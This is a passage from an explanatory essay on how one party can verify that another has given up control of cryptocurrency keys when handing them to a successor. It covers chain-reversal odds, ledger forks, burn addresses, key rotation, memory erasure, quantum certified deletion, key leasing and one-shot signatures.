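If q is less than half, the solution that applies is r = q/(1 − q). If A has a tenth of the mining power, r is 1/9, and its chance of ever catching up from six blocks behind is (1/9)⁶, or about one in 530,000. If A has half the mining power or more, r is 1, and A always catches up eventually.

B's real odds are worse, because A can start on its secret chain as soon as it pays and may already have a few blocks when the honest chain has six. According to *Close Latency–Security Trade-off for the Nakamoto Consensus* (2020), Nakamoto estimated that waiting for six blocks defeats this attack at least 99.9% of the time if the attacker has a tenth of the mining power. To get the same guarantee against every possible attack, B must wait for 45 blocks. Miners add a block about every ten minutes, so this takes seven and a half hours instead of one.

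Waiting for six blocks is therefore only a convention, as *Decentralized Consensus from Quantum Proof of Position* (2026) points out, and a reversal always remains possible. Blocks can also drop out of the chain by accident, when two miners find one at nearly the same time. *When Can You Trust Bitcoin?* (2025) ties the waiting time to the value of the payment. If blocks take a second to cross the network, it arrives at about six blocks for a $100 payment, so B should wait longer for forty million dollars.

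The Ethereum ledger now relies on votes instead of puzzles. *Wonderboom* (2026) describes almost a million validators, each with a deposit of 32 ether, the ledger's currency, locked up. A payment becomes final after two consecutive voting periods in which at least two thirds of them take part, which takes about 15 minutes on average. In such systems, B doesn't have to judge the shrinking probability of a reversal, but it must assume that enough voters are honest.

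### When the users change the record

Banks can often reverse a mistaken payment, whereas *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes ledger payments as impossible to reverse. No single user can reverse one, but the users together could, because they decide which software to run and the software determines who owns what.

In 2016 thousands of people put ether into the DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. In June an attacker found a mistake in the program and drained about $50 million. Under the ledger's rules, the attacker now controlled the money. Some users wanted to change the ledger to get it back. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make this decision, and asked the community instead.

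Five days later, most of the network switched to new software. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that block 1,920,000 contained an "irregular state change" that moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, from which the fund's investors could withdraw it. About 85% of miners had joined the new version. The Ethereum Foundation's technical specification, *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, describes the change as a transfer from a list of accounts, and nobody needed the private keys to those accounts to make it.

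A minority kept using the old ledger, which still recorded the attacker's gains, under the name Ethereum Classic. The two ledgers are identical up to that block and differ after it. So B also has to know which version other people will treat as real if the users ever split.

Such interventions still happen. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a theft of $220 million on the Sui ledger in May 2025. The validators froze $162 million of it by refusing to process payments from two addresses, and a vote with 90.9% of the stake in favour then authorised its recovery. The paper also cites a scan of 166 ledgers that found 16 with working functions for freezing funds and another 19 that could add them with minor changes.

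The people who run a ledger's computers don't always act as a safeguard against changes to its records. Lynham and Goodell (2025), in *Defining DLT Immutability*, interviewed seven operators from a family of ledgers called Cosmos. Some had knowingly installed upgrades that altered balances, and one reported not reading the code, partly because objecting would make no difference. Lynham and Goodell conclude that these ledgers are immutable only as long as governance that users regard as legitimate doesn't change them.

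A can't use this override alone. A would have to persuade thousands of strangers to undo a handover that A had publicly announced as final. The DAO and Sui interventions both followed thefts, so A's best chance would be to pretend that the money had been stolen, and B would at least have warning of that campaign.

### The case against proving exclusivity

When A says that it transferred the money, it claims that a certain record exists, and B only has to find it. When A says that the successor has exclusive control, it claims that a usable copy of the key exists nowhere else. B can't confirm this by questioning A, for the following reasons:

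1. One record settles a claim that something exists, but a claim that something exists nowhere covers every place where it could be.
2. Anyone can copy ordinary digital information without leaving a trace on the original.
3. A predecessor with a hidden copy can send exactly the same messages as an honest one.
4. A copy that nobody uses produces no evidence.

If all this is right, B has to rely on assumptions about where copies could be and who could have made them.

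It is easy to check that something is absent when there is a complete record to search. B can confirm in seconds that no payment has left an address since March, because the ledger lists every payment. But there is no complete list of the places where A could keep a key. A Bitcoin key is only 32 bytes long, so it fits on a slip of paper, in an old backup or in an employee's memory.

Proving the transfer is slightly harder than finding a record of it. The ledger shows which address received the money, but not whether A' controls that address. B can send A' a random number and ask for a signature on it, which proves that someone in contact with B has the key. But A could be producing the signature for A'. To know that the money went to A' and not to a new address of A's, B needs some evidence that only A' controls the key.

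The point about copying applies to all ordinary data. Broadbent and Islam's *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* gives the example of someone who receives an encrypted file and later claims to have deleted it. The recipient can't prove this to the sender, because they could have copied the file beforehand and could decrypt the copy once they get the key. The paper's solution encodes part of the message in quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly. Copying ordinary data may leave an entry in a computer's log, but the log belongs to A, and A may have made the copy years before B took an interest.

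For the third step, compare an honest A, which deletes its key, with a cheating A, which first saves the key to a drive in a desk drawer and then runs exactly the same program as the honest one. Whatever B asks, and however cleverly it randomises its questions, it gets the same answers with the same probabilities. For any test based on those answers,

Pr(pass | A kept a copy) = Pr(pass | A kept none).

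In the earlier example, a clean search of A's machines multiplied the odds of an override by the miss rate, 0.2. A pass in this test multiplies them by 1, so if B was 90% sure that A was cheating, it will still be 90% sure after a million questions. B learned something from the search because the result depended on what was on the machines, rather than on what A chose to send.

This argument is valid, but it covers only messages. B can also watch the handover, send inspectors, or rely on hardware that creates keys internally and never releases them. In some cases the law presumes that a party has exclusive control. The argument also doesn't establish how suspicious B should be to begin with.

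The ledger provides good evidence for the fourth step. El Khatib and Legout (2025), in *Bitcoin Burn Addresses*, examined all 1.28 billion Bitcoin addresses in use up to April 2024 and found that about 43 million had never sent any money. Some of the owners may be saving, others have lost their keys or died, and some of the addresses never had a key that anyone knew. These cases look the same on the ledger. El Khatib and Legout could identify only 7,905 addresses as permanently out of use, which they recognised by how the addresses were written.

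If A has passed up chances to use an override, that is some evidence that it doesn't have one. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A has an override, and that each year brings an opportunity that a cheating A would take with probability 0.3. Five years without any sign of an override multiply the odds by 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, which brings B's estimate down to 14%. But those years are not evidence if A is saving its override for one very large gain, and B usually has to decide long before they have passed. B might also miss the override when A does use it, because a payment that A signs with a copied key looks exactly like one that A' signs.

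### Proving knowledge and proving ignorance

It is surprisingly easy to prove that you know a secret without revealing it. In a scheme that the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published in 1989, the private key is a number x and the public key is y = gˣ, where g is a number that everyone knows. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed large number, like hours on a clock, which is what keeps x hidden. A' proves to B that it knows x as follows:

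1. A' picks a random number r and sends B the value t = gʳ.
2. B replies with a random number c.
3. A' sends back s = r + cx.
4. B checks that gˢ equals t · yᶜ.

The check succeeds because gʳ⁺ᶜˣ = gʳ · (gˣ)ᶜ. B doesn't learn x, because the random r disguises it. But if A' could answer two different challenges, c₁ and c₂, for the same t, anyone could use the answers to calculate x = (s₁ − s₂)/(c₁ − c₂). Whoever can reliably answer B's challenges can therefore work out x, which is what cryptographers mean by knowing a secret.

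No similar test can show that A does not know x, because a party that knows x can ignore it and do anything an ignorant party can do. A Finnish speaker can prove in a minute that they know the language by talking, but they can also fail any Finnish exam on purpose. In the same way, A can deliberately fail every challenge.

*Proofs of Ignorance and Applications to 2-Message Witness Hiding* (Deshpande and Kalai, 2018) nevertheless shows how to prove a lack of knowledge in a special setting. The prover generates a new problem together with a proof that it doesn't know the solution, rather than starting from a problem someone else has chosen.

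This is possible with public keys. Suppose a trustworthy random process has produced a public key Y, and nobody knows its private key. A picks a random number r, calculates the public key Y' = Y · gʳ, and publishes Y' and r. If A knew the private key for Y', it could subtract r to get the private key for Y. So anyone who believes that nobody knows the private key for Y should also believe that A doesn't know the one for Y'.

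Deshpande and Kalai's general result covers a class of problems that are hard on average and can be disguised in this way as random new ones. The proof takes a single message if the two sides share a reference string, a piece of data that both trust. If A had secretly chosen that data itself, as it might have chosen Y in the example, the proof would be worthless.

This method doesn't help an agent prove it has forgotten a key. It works only for secrets the prover never knew, and A certainly knew its old key because it used that key to sign payments. A also can't pass Y' on to its successor as a working key, because A' wouldn't know the private key either.

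### Burning money

People can also verifiably destroy digital money. *Proof-of-Burn*, by Karantias, Kiayias and Zindros, traces the practice to August 2010 and the idea of using it as a proof to Iain Stewart in 2012. An address is normally made by hashing a key, but anyone can write one down without starting from a key. Nobody knows how to reverse the hash function to find a key for such an address, so nobody can spend money sent there.

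B then has to be sure that the address came first. An obvious pattern is good evidence. The address that encodes only zeros has received more than 50,000 payments, and it is extremely unlikely that anyone happened to generate a key for it. Short patterns are weak evidence, because some people generate millions of keys until they find an address that contains their name. El Khatib and Legout calculated that matching eleven chosen characters in Bitcoin's older address format would take about 790,000 years at a million tries per second, so they required at least eleven. By their count, people have burned 3,197.61 bitcoins, worth $295 million in November 2024, and more than 99% of that went to three addresses.

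Karantias and colleagues devised a method that needs no visible pattern. A chooses any text as a tag, hashes it, and flips the last bit of the hash to get the address. After sending the money, A shows B the tag, and B repeats the calculation. To spend the money, A would need a public key whose hash differs from the tag's hash only in the last bit.

Bitcoin's address hashes are 160 bits long. Someone who computes n hashes has about n²/2 pairs to compare, and each pair has a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ chance of differing in only the last bit. After a billion billion hashes, the chance of finding such a pair is only about one in three trillion, if the hash function behaves like a random one. The bit must be flipped because otherwise A could use its own public key as the tag, and the address would be an ordinary one that A could spend from.

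El Khatib and Legout note that "provably unspendable", the usual term for such addresses, is technically an overstatement. There are about 2²⁵⁶ possible keys and only 2¹⁶⁰ addresses, so a working key almost certainly exists for every address. A burn shows only that nobody could feasibly know that key, which is enough for B. The ledger's users could still agree to give the money back, as they did after the DAO theft.

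If a cheating A knew a key to the address, it could not feasibly also produce a tag for that address. It therefore can't send the same messages as an honest A, so the argument from identical messages doesn't apply here.

For the same reason, A can't use a burn to hand money to a working successor. A tag proves that nobody, including A', can spend the money. If A' has a key, the address is an ordinary one, and an ordinary address is the same no matter how many people know its key. Burning can't fund the shared project, but it can still be useful if A only wants to show that it has given something up, as the general did with the bridge.

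A program that holds money on a ledger comes closer to what A needs. No private key is involved, so the money can move only in the ways the program's code allows. B can read all of them and check for an override, as it could with payments.

Elem and Talmon describe what B might find there. The exchange Balancer gave its team a time-limited power to pause trading in each of its pools. When an attacker stole from the pools in November 2025, the team could protect the newer ones, but its power over some older ones had expired. Nobody could stop the theft from those pools, and users suffered painful losses. After the same attack, a group of seven stakeholders in another project, StakeWise, recovered $20.7 million by using a built-in power to destroy tokens in the attacker's wallet and recreate them elsewhere. They then started a vote to give up that power.

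Reading the code can't rule out a change to the ledger itself, though, and it works only if the successor is simple enough to run on the ledger. A' is probably too complex for that, since it has to negotiate with B and manage a warehouse full of computers.

### Changing the key

A' will therefore need a private key, which brings back the problem of copies. But A' can change the lock, as the house buyer did. For digital keys, this is called key rotation. A' creates a new key pair on its own machine and tells A only the address. A then signs a transfer of everything to that address.

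B can see on the ledger that the old address is empty. Once the transfer is too deep in the chain to reverse, A can even publish the old private key. Any reader could then take anything of value that the key still controlled on the ledger, so B no longer needs to wonder who has a copy.

So B needs to check who knows the new key rather than whether A deleted the old one. This is much easier to establish, because the old key may have spent years on laptops and backup drives and been handled by former employees, while the new key is a few minutes old and should exist on only one machine. B can watch that machine, much as it watches the construction of A' in Freeman's procedure.

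But the argument from identical messages also applies to the new key. If A built the machine, it may have rigged the random number generator so that it can work out which key A' will pick. The resulting address would look as random as any other, and A' might not know anything was wrong.

If A knew the new key for even one minute, it could sign an order that pays the money back, delete the key and keep the order. B could then search everything A owns and find no key. A similar trick worked after the Balancer theft. The operators of the Sonic ledger froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours, but Elem and Talmon report that 78.5% of the funds were still lost. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker got around it with signed permissions and an address that wasn't frozen. A' can cancel any such order by moving the money again, to a key that it creates after A has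 lost all access to its machine.

Rotation works only where someone or something checks the key each time someone uses it, such as a ledger, a server or a door lock. It does nothing for information. If A gives A' a list of customers, A still knows who they are. Each asset also needs its own rotation, so A' has to change the warehouse locks, change the passwords on all the computers, and find every account that would send a password reset to one of A's old email addresses.

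### The safe and the friend's console

A 2026 essay on verifying promises describes what B still has to trust. In its example, a child promises not to play a video game during exam week, and the parents lock the console in a safe with a timer. They can test the lock and the timer until they are satisfied. But the child could play on a friend's console, which the parents can't rule out by inspecting the safe. The essay distinguishes trust in the mechanism, which comes from testing, from trust in its context, which comes from knowing the people and institutions involved.

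In A's handover, the mechanism is the ledger with its signatures and hashes. The context includes the machine that created the new key, the passwords nobody remembered to change, and the users who could rewrite the ledger.

The parents could also install an app that alerts them when someone starts the game, but the alert would come only after the child had broken the promise. Similarly, B can see on the ledger when money leaves the successor's address. This helps only if B still has time to respond and can tell that A made the payment rather than A'.

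Suppose that after 45 blocks, B sees a one in a thousand chance that someone will reverse the transfer, and a one in ten chance that A can work out the new key. If these risks are independent, the probability that at least one of them is real is

1 − 0.999 × 0.9 = 0.101.

This is just low enough for the mutual handover, where B could accept about 0.13. If the stakes were higher and B could accept only 0.05, waiting for more blocks would gain it almost nothing, because the total would still be 0.100 even if the chance of a reversal fell to one in a million. B would do better to examine the machine that made the key. If that reduced its doubt about the key from 10% to 4%, the total would fall to 0.041.

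## Proving that a key has been destroyed

Replacing a key doesn't always make the old one useless. If A once encrypted an archive and somebody copied it, the original key will always decrypt that copy, so B wants evidence that A has destroyed the key. Even when A' can create a new key, it may have to do so on one of the computers in A's warehouse, where A could have left a program that records it. B then wants evidence that nothing of A's is left on the machine.

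### Files, devices and copies

Deleting a file usually just removes its entry from an index and marks the space as free. The contents remain until something overwrites them. *Bitcoin Covenants* (Swambo, Hommel and colleagues, 2020) describes more thorough methods from guidelines on cleaning storage media. Clearing a device means overwriting it so that recovery software finds nothing. Purging should also prevent recovery in a laboratory, for example by exposing a magnetic drive to a strong magnetic field. The last resort is to burn, shred, melt or pulverise the device. Overwriting may not be enough because flash memory retains a faint trace of its earlier charge, which someone with an electron microscope might be able to read.

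Suppose A signs a message with a key stored on a drive, then shreds the drive while B watches. B now knows that one copy of the key existed and is gone. But A could have written the key on paper beforehand, and the shredding would have looked the same, so B can't tell whether any copies remain.

B learns more if the key never left the object that A destroys. Swambo and colleagues suggest using cheap signing devices that create a key, sign with it and are then shredded. Shredding the device rules out a copy on a slip of paper only if the device couldn't reveal its key, which B can't confirm from the shredding. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes deletion on a single device as unreliable, because malware, a dishonest supplier or a side channel (a leak through something like power consumption) may already have exposed the key.

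### Filling the memory

B can't rely on a device's own report of what it contains, since a rigged device would leave out the key. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed a method for small devices such as wireless sensors, in which B fills the device's memory with its own data. If B knows how much the memory can hold and confirms that it holds that much of B's data, there is no room left for A's key.

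The test works as follows:

1. B sends the device enough random data to fill its whole writable memory.
2. The device stores the data over whatever was there before.
3. The device sends everything back.
4. B checks that nothing is missing or different.

A small program in read-only memory, which A's software can't alter, does the storing and sending.

Sending everything back is slow over a weak radio link, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version in which the device returns a short answer that depends on all the data. The last part of the random data, at least 128 bits, serves as the key for a message authentication code, a hash that also depends on a key. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, so it has to store the rest of the data first. With an ordinary hash, it could update the hash as the data arrived and throw each piece away. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes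 of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds, and the fastest version of the calculation took another 28 seconds.

Suppose the sensor tries to keep a 32-byte Bitcoin key. It has to discard 32 bytes (256 bits) of the random data, which it can't compress because they have no pattern. If B asks for all the data back, the sensor has to guess the missing bits, and its chance of success is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. In the short version, it can guess the answer instead. If the answer is 128 bits long, the chance of success is 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

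Smaller secrets are easier to hide. Remembering which of two accounts A secretly controls takes only one bit, and the device can guess the missing bit of test data correctly half of the time. B can counter this by repeating the full test with new data. After 20 rounds, the chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million.

All this depends on B knowing exactly how much memory the device has. Perito and Tsudik assume that A hasn't modified the hardware, for example by adding a memory chip. Even in an unmodified device, a key can fit into a very small area of memory that isn't overwritten. The basic version of their program needs 200 bytes of working memory, which it can't fill with random data, and the sensor's chip reserves another 96 bytes for registers and input and output. They suggest including the working memory in the calculation, since B can predict what it should contain.

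One of their shortcuts is also much better at finding malware than at finding keys. To save time, the device runs the calculation on 512 of the 5,120 blocks, chosen at random. If malware occupies 51 blocks, their formula gives a 99.4% chance of detecting it (they print 99.94%, which seems to be a slip). But a 32-byte key fits into one 128-byte block, so the chance of detecting it is only about 10%.

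The device must also have no outside help during the test. Otherwise it could send the random data to a laptop in the next room, which would work out the answer while the key stayed on the device. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the device's radio so that it can communicate only with B.

A copy of the key on a slip of paper would survive this test too, because the test covers only what is inside the device. The test is better suited to the warehouse computers, which B wants to clean before A' runs on them. B can even install A' during the test by replacing the random data with an encrypted copy of A', which looks random to the device. When the device has passed, B sends the decryption key, and the device decrypts the data that erased its old contents to get A'. Large computers would be harder to clean than sensors, though. A server with four terabytes of storage would take over an hour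 to fill at a gigabyte per second, and its network card and drives contain small memories of their own.

### Timing a distant helper

Cutting off all communication can be difficult, especially with a machine that A built. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) lets the device communicate with a helper, provided the helper is far away. B fills the memory as before, then asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, with a strict time limit for each answer. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a helper one kilometre away adds at least 6.7 microseconds to any answer it supplies. If B's limit is tight enough, the device has to answer from its own memory.

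In the second protocol, B sends less data. It sends a short seed, from which the device calculates a long series of values that fill its memory. Each value depends on several others in a pattern that makes any missing value slow to recalculate, so a device that has deleted some values will answer too late. A third protocol is faster but less secure.

Bursuc and colleagues prove that the second protocol erases all but a small proportion of the memory. That is good enough against most malware, but a key may fit in the remainder. In the first protocol, a device that discards one of its 5,120 blocks will still answer 512 random questions correctly about 90% of the time. B would need to ask about 24,000 questions to have a 99% chance of catching it.

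*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) analysed cheating devices with helpers beyond a minimum distance, using a model that treats messages as abstract symbols. Bursuc and colleagues object that such a model can't show how much data a device has kept or how likely its cheating is to succeed. There is also little practical evidence. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* reports that nobody had previously compared the existing protocols in the same experimental setting, and that the teams that had tried them on real devices hadn't published their code.

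### Signing once and deleting the key

If A can decide in advance what should happen to its money, it may not need a working key at all. Swambo and colleagues call their method a deleted-key covenant. Suppose A wants its forty million dollars to go to the shared project and nowhere else:

1. A creates a new key pair.
2. A writes a transaction that pays the money from the new key's address to the project, and signs it with the new private key.
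3. A deletes the private key.
4. A moves the money to the new address.

The signed transaction is now the only way to get the money out. Anyone who has it can publish it, but nobody can change the destination, because that would require a new signature. A can also sign a series of transactions with delays between them, or several alternatives of which only one can go through. But it has to sign every transaction that might be needed before it deletes the key. Signing also fixes the miners' fee, and if the fee turns out to be too low, the payment may wait for a long time.

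A could still have kept the key, and the ledger wouldn't show it because the address looks the same either way. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) points out that such a covenant relies on procedures outside the ledger's rules. Swambo and colleagues write that in general one party can't prove to another that it has deleted a key. Their solution is for everyone who needs convincing to take part.

A and B can set up an address that requires a signature from each of them. They both sign the permitted transaction, and B then deletes its key. B doesn't need to know whether A deleted the other key, because A's signature is useless without B's. In general, if any m of an address's n keys can move the money, at least n − m + 1 keys must be deleted to block any other transaction. For example, if an address has five keys and requires three, three must be deleted so that the remaining two aren't enough.

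This is good evidence for B, but not for a third firm that hears about it later, because A and B might both have kept their keys and it is too late for the third firm to take part. Swambo and colleagues consider the method somewhat impractical between adversaries. For example, one participant can stall while everyone else's keys are still exposed to theft, and those who hold the signed transaction may have no reason to pass it on.

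The same arrangement protects a single owner against faulty deletion. Suppose each signing device has a 10% chance of leaking its key. If an address needs signatures from three devices, all three have to leak, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the leaks are independent. Devices from the same factory may share a flaw, so Swambo and colleagues recommend using different manufacturers. One drawback, according to *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults*, is that the devices have to communicate to sign, which keeps each key in existence longer.

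Swambo and colleagues also describe a covenant in which there is no key to delete. In a simple form of Schnorr's scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, t and s, and it is valid if gˢ = t · yᶜ, where y is the public key and c is a hash of t and the transaction. Normally the signer starts with a key and calculates a signature. But anyone can also pick t and s first and solve the equation for the public key:

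y = (gˢ / t)^(1/c).

The signature is then valid for that one transaction. To find the private key, someone would have to know the number r for which t = gʳ. If t comes from an obvious source, such as the hash of a famous sentence, nobody could feasibly know r. This resembles burning money, except that the signed transaction can still move it. B can verify all this without watching anyone delete a key.

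Bitcoin's original signature scheme allows the same trick with a different formula, but the ledger's rules prevented it when Swambo and colleagues wrote. A signature had to cover the identity of the deposit it spends, which depends on the address and therefore on y, so nobody could calculate y first. They pointed out that a rule change others had proposed for a different purpose would remove this circularity.

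### Certified deletion

Broadbent and Islam's encryption scheme uses quantum states that can't be copied to let a recipient prove that they can no longer read a message. The states are made of qubits, which are physical systems such as single photons. A sender can store a bit in a qubit in either of two ways, called bases. Measuring the qubit in the same basis gives the recipient the right bit, but measuring it in the other basis gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the original bit is lost.

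Suppose B gives A an encrypted secret and later wants proof that A can no longer read it. To keep the example small, the secret is a single bit. B prepares eight qubits with random bits, four in a message basis and four in a check basis, and mixes them up:

| Qubit | Basis | Bit stored by B | Result if A deletes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | message | 1 | random |
| 2 | check | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | check | 1 | 1 |
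| 4 | message | 1 | random |
| 5 | message | 0 | random |
| 6 | check | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | message | 1 | random |
| 8 | check | 0 | 0 |

B disguises the secret by flipping it if the message qubits contain an odd number of ones, as they do here. It sends A the disguised bit and the qubits, but not the list of bases. To delete the secret, A measures all eight qubits in the check basis and reports the results, which are ordinary bits, as the certificate. B compares the results for qubits 2, 3, 6 and 8 with its own record. If they match, B can safely publish the list of bases, because A's measurements have destroyed the four message bits.

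A could try to cheat by measuring every qubit in the message basis and waiting for the list to find out which results matter. But its results for the four check qubits would be random, so it would have to guess what B stored there, with a 1 in 16 chance of success. With k check qubits the chance is 1 in 2ᵏ, or about one in a million for k = 20.

A can also cheat by measuring just one qubit in the message basis. Half the time this is a message qubit and B won't notice. Otherwise A has to guess one check bit, so overall it passes three times out of four. But learning one message bit isn't enough, because A needs all four to undo the disguise. Broadbent and Islam use a hash function in the same way, so that a few stolen bits are useless.

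B must wait for the certificate before it reveals the bases. If A knew the bases first, it could measure each qubit in the right basis, read the secret and still send a perfect certificate. So A can prove only that it has given up the chance to read something, not that it has forgotten something it once read. The method therefore can't be used for A's old signing key, which A chose itself and has known in ordinary form for years. It could work for a backup, though. A' could leave A a copy of its key encoded in qubits, in case the machine running A' fails in the first month, and later have A prove that it can't open the copy.

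In that case, A' would hold the record for checking the certificate, and B would have to take its word for the result. Later schemes let anyone check the certificate. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extended the idea to public-key encryption, in which anybody can encrypt a message for the owner of a key, and raised the question of public checking. *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing It* (2026) describes schemes in which anyone can check a certificate with a public key. If the certificate is valid, even the secret decryption key won't recover the message. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) keeps the number of qubits for each encrypted bit constant, whereas in earlier schemes it grew with the level of security. Public checking only takes some additional qubits that contain a signature.

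Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi (2023), in *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion*, carried out the first experiment. They stored information in the twist of single photons, using two, four or eight different states. Real equipment makes mistakes, so B has to accept a few wrong check results, but if it accepts too many, A can cheat. The errors stayed well below the limit in all three versions:

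| States per photon | Measured error rate | Highest safe error rate | Message bits per photon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.96% | 11.00% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 18.93% | 1.60 |
| 8 | 7.2% | 24.70% | 1.85 |

The equipment had no quantum memory, so the recipient couldn't store the photons and had to choose whether to read or delete each one as it arrived. Hufnagel and colleagues suggest that, for now, a sender could keep sending the same key or software licence, and the recipient would prove that it had deleted each copy until one was needed.

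### Keys on loan

Certified deletion applies to a message that the holder hasn't read, but A needs to use a key before giving it up. Secure key leasing allows this. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (Kitagawa, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager who lends a deputy signing authority during a holiday. With an ordinary key, the manager would have to replace the key afterwards and tell everyone the new public key. A leased key is a quantum state, and the deputy can prove that it has been destroyed.

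The method for leasing a decryption key builds on the two bases. The lessor creates two ordinary keys for each position in a message, and senders encrypt the bit in that position once for each key. The borrower gets a single key at some positions and a superposition, a quantum combination of both keys, at the others. Both keys decrypt to the same bit, so decrypting a message doesn't reveal which key was used. Decryption therefore leaves the superposition intact, and the borrower can use it repeatedly. But to write a key down, the borrower has to measure the state, which collapses the superposition to one of the two keys. To give the keys up, the borrower measures everything in the check basis, and the lessor looks for the pattern that only intact superpositions can produce.

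Early schemes required the lessor to have a quantum computer. Kitagawa and colleagues' framework lets a lessor with an ordinary computer lease and revoke keys by exchanging ordinary messages, while the borrower does all the quantum computation. It covers decryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom functions, which produce random-looking numbers from a key. Its security depends on the difficulty of learning with errors, a problem about solving noisy equations that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. *Computational Certified Deletion Property of Magic Square Game* (2025) achieves a similar result with a different method, but Kitagawa and colleagues point out that its proof needs an additional conjecture.

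*The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, October 2026) proves more generally that, if learning with errors is hard, a lessor with an ordinary computer can revoke a key from any leasing scheme that has an efficient quantum check. The two sides run the check together on the borrower's machine without revealing the lessor's secret checking data to the borrower. At the end, the lessor gets the result and the protocol discards the key.

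In key leasing, a lessor who forgives errors caused by noise can let a cheating borrower keep a working key. Xu and Takeuchi (2026), in *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption*, give an example in which senders repeat a one-bit message at all n positions, so that a few damaged keys don't matter, and the lessor forgives one wrong result. A borrower can then delete n − 1 of the keys honestly, keep the last one and make up its result. The borrower always passes and can still read every message. Xu and Takeuchi avoid this by spreading each message over many positions with an error-correcting code, so that one key reveals too little, and calculating how many wrong results the lessor can safely forgive. They present their scheme as the first that tolerates errors. It adds no quantum operations to the earlier design it builds on.

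In A's handover, a leased key could show that A has lost its power to sign. But the lessor, who created the key, can keep the ordinary keys used to make its quantum state and still sign with them. If B is the lessor, it can verify that A can no longer sign, but B can then override A', which A' may not accept. If A is the lessor, it can still sign after returning the leased key.

When someone else is the lessor, B also wants to check the deletion certificate. In the schemes of Kitagawa and colleagues, the lessor can safely publish its checking data once it has a valid certificate. B can then repeat the check, but must trust that the lessor didn't give A the data beforehand.

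### Keys that work only once

In a one-shot signature scheme, the signer creates its own pair of keys, without a lessor, and publishes the public one. Signing destroys the private key, so even its creator can sign only one message with it.

For example, suppose that the valid signatures for a certain public key are the three-bit strings with an odd number of ones, which are 001, 010, 100 and 111. The private key is a superposition of all four. Strings that start with 0 sign the message "no", and strings that start with 1 sign "yes". To sign "yes", the owner measures the first qubit. If the result is 0, a further operation can turn it into a 1, but only while the other qubits are still in superposition. The owner then measures the other qubits and gets, say, 111, which is the signature and all that remains of the key.

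Here anyone can see that 001 would be a valid "no". In a real scheme the set is enormous, and people check signatures with an obfuscated program, which runs normally but hides how it works. The program confirms that a string belongs to the set without revealing how to find another.

*On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) explains how to pay someone with one-shot keys. The recipient creates a new key pair and sends the public key to the payer. The payer signs it with its own one-shot key, which transfers the money and leaves the payer unable to transfer it again.

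If A held its resources this way, a single signature naming the public key of A' would show B that A had handed them over and couldn't sign another order. It would also rule out an order that A had signed earlier and hidden, because the key could never have produced both. Nobody could have a spare copy of the new key, since it too is a quantum state. But B wouldn't know who held that state. A might hold it and pretend that A' does, and asking for a test signature would use up the key.

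For several years nobody knew whether such keys were possible. Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry defined one-shot signatures in 2020, but their security proof contained an error that appears to be fatal. Shmueli and Zhandry gave the first construction proven secure under widely studied assumptions, namely that learning with errors is hard and that a strong form of program obfuscation exists. Their design signs one bit at a time. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025) gives a scheme that signs many bits at once, and *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025) gives one that has shorter signatures and needs less quantum memory. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026) shows how to build one-shot signatures from ordinary signature schemes that meet a certain security condition. The resulting signatures can be checked with the ordinary procedure,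 which could make them easier to introduce.

*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) works out the circuits in detail. The smallest version needs 206 logical qubits (qubits protected against errors) and about 226,000 operations to create a key. It has only 16 possible public keys, so it offers no real security. The largest version in the paper needs 2,438 logical qubits, about 678 million operations to create a key and up to 761 million to sign one bit.

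These figures exclude the obfuscation, which still requires far too much computation. Muraleedharan and colleagues also simplified the original design to save operations, and found that the simplification allows two attacks. In one, an attacker who knows a public key feeds a specially prepared state into the key-making circuit and gets a second copy of the private key. In the other, the attacker runs two circuits on linked inputs and gets two copies of a new key, each of which can sign a different message. They outline a defence but leave its details and proof to future work.

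Even the full design has a secret that somebody must destroy. Before anyone can create keys, a trusted party picks a secret number, a short string of ordinary bits, and uses it to produce the obfuscated programs. Muraleedharan and colleagues note that anyone who recovers this number can recreate private keys and sign again. So B can be sure that A's key is gone only if it believes that whoever ran the setup kept no copy of the number.

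## Keys split among several holders

B's doubts about deletion all concern one party that once had a whole secret and may have copied it. If several parties each hold only a piece of the key, a copy of one piece is useless by itself. A threshold scheme divides a key so that a set number of holders must act together to use it. Suppose nine firms hold pieces of the key to the forty million dollars, any five of them can sign a payment, and all have agreed to sign only payments that follow the published strategy of A'. B then has to judge whether A could get five of the firms to act for it.

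### Dividing a secret

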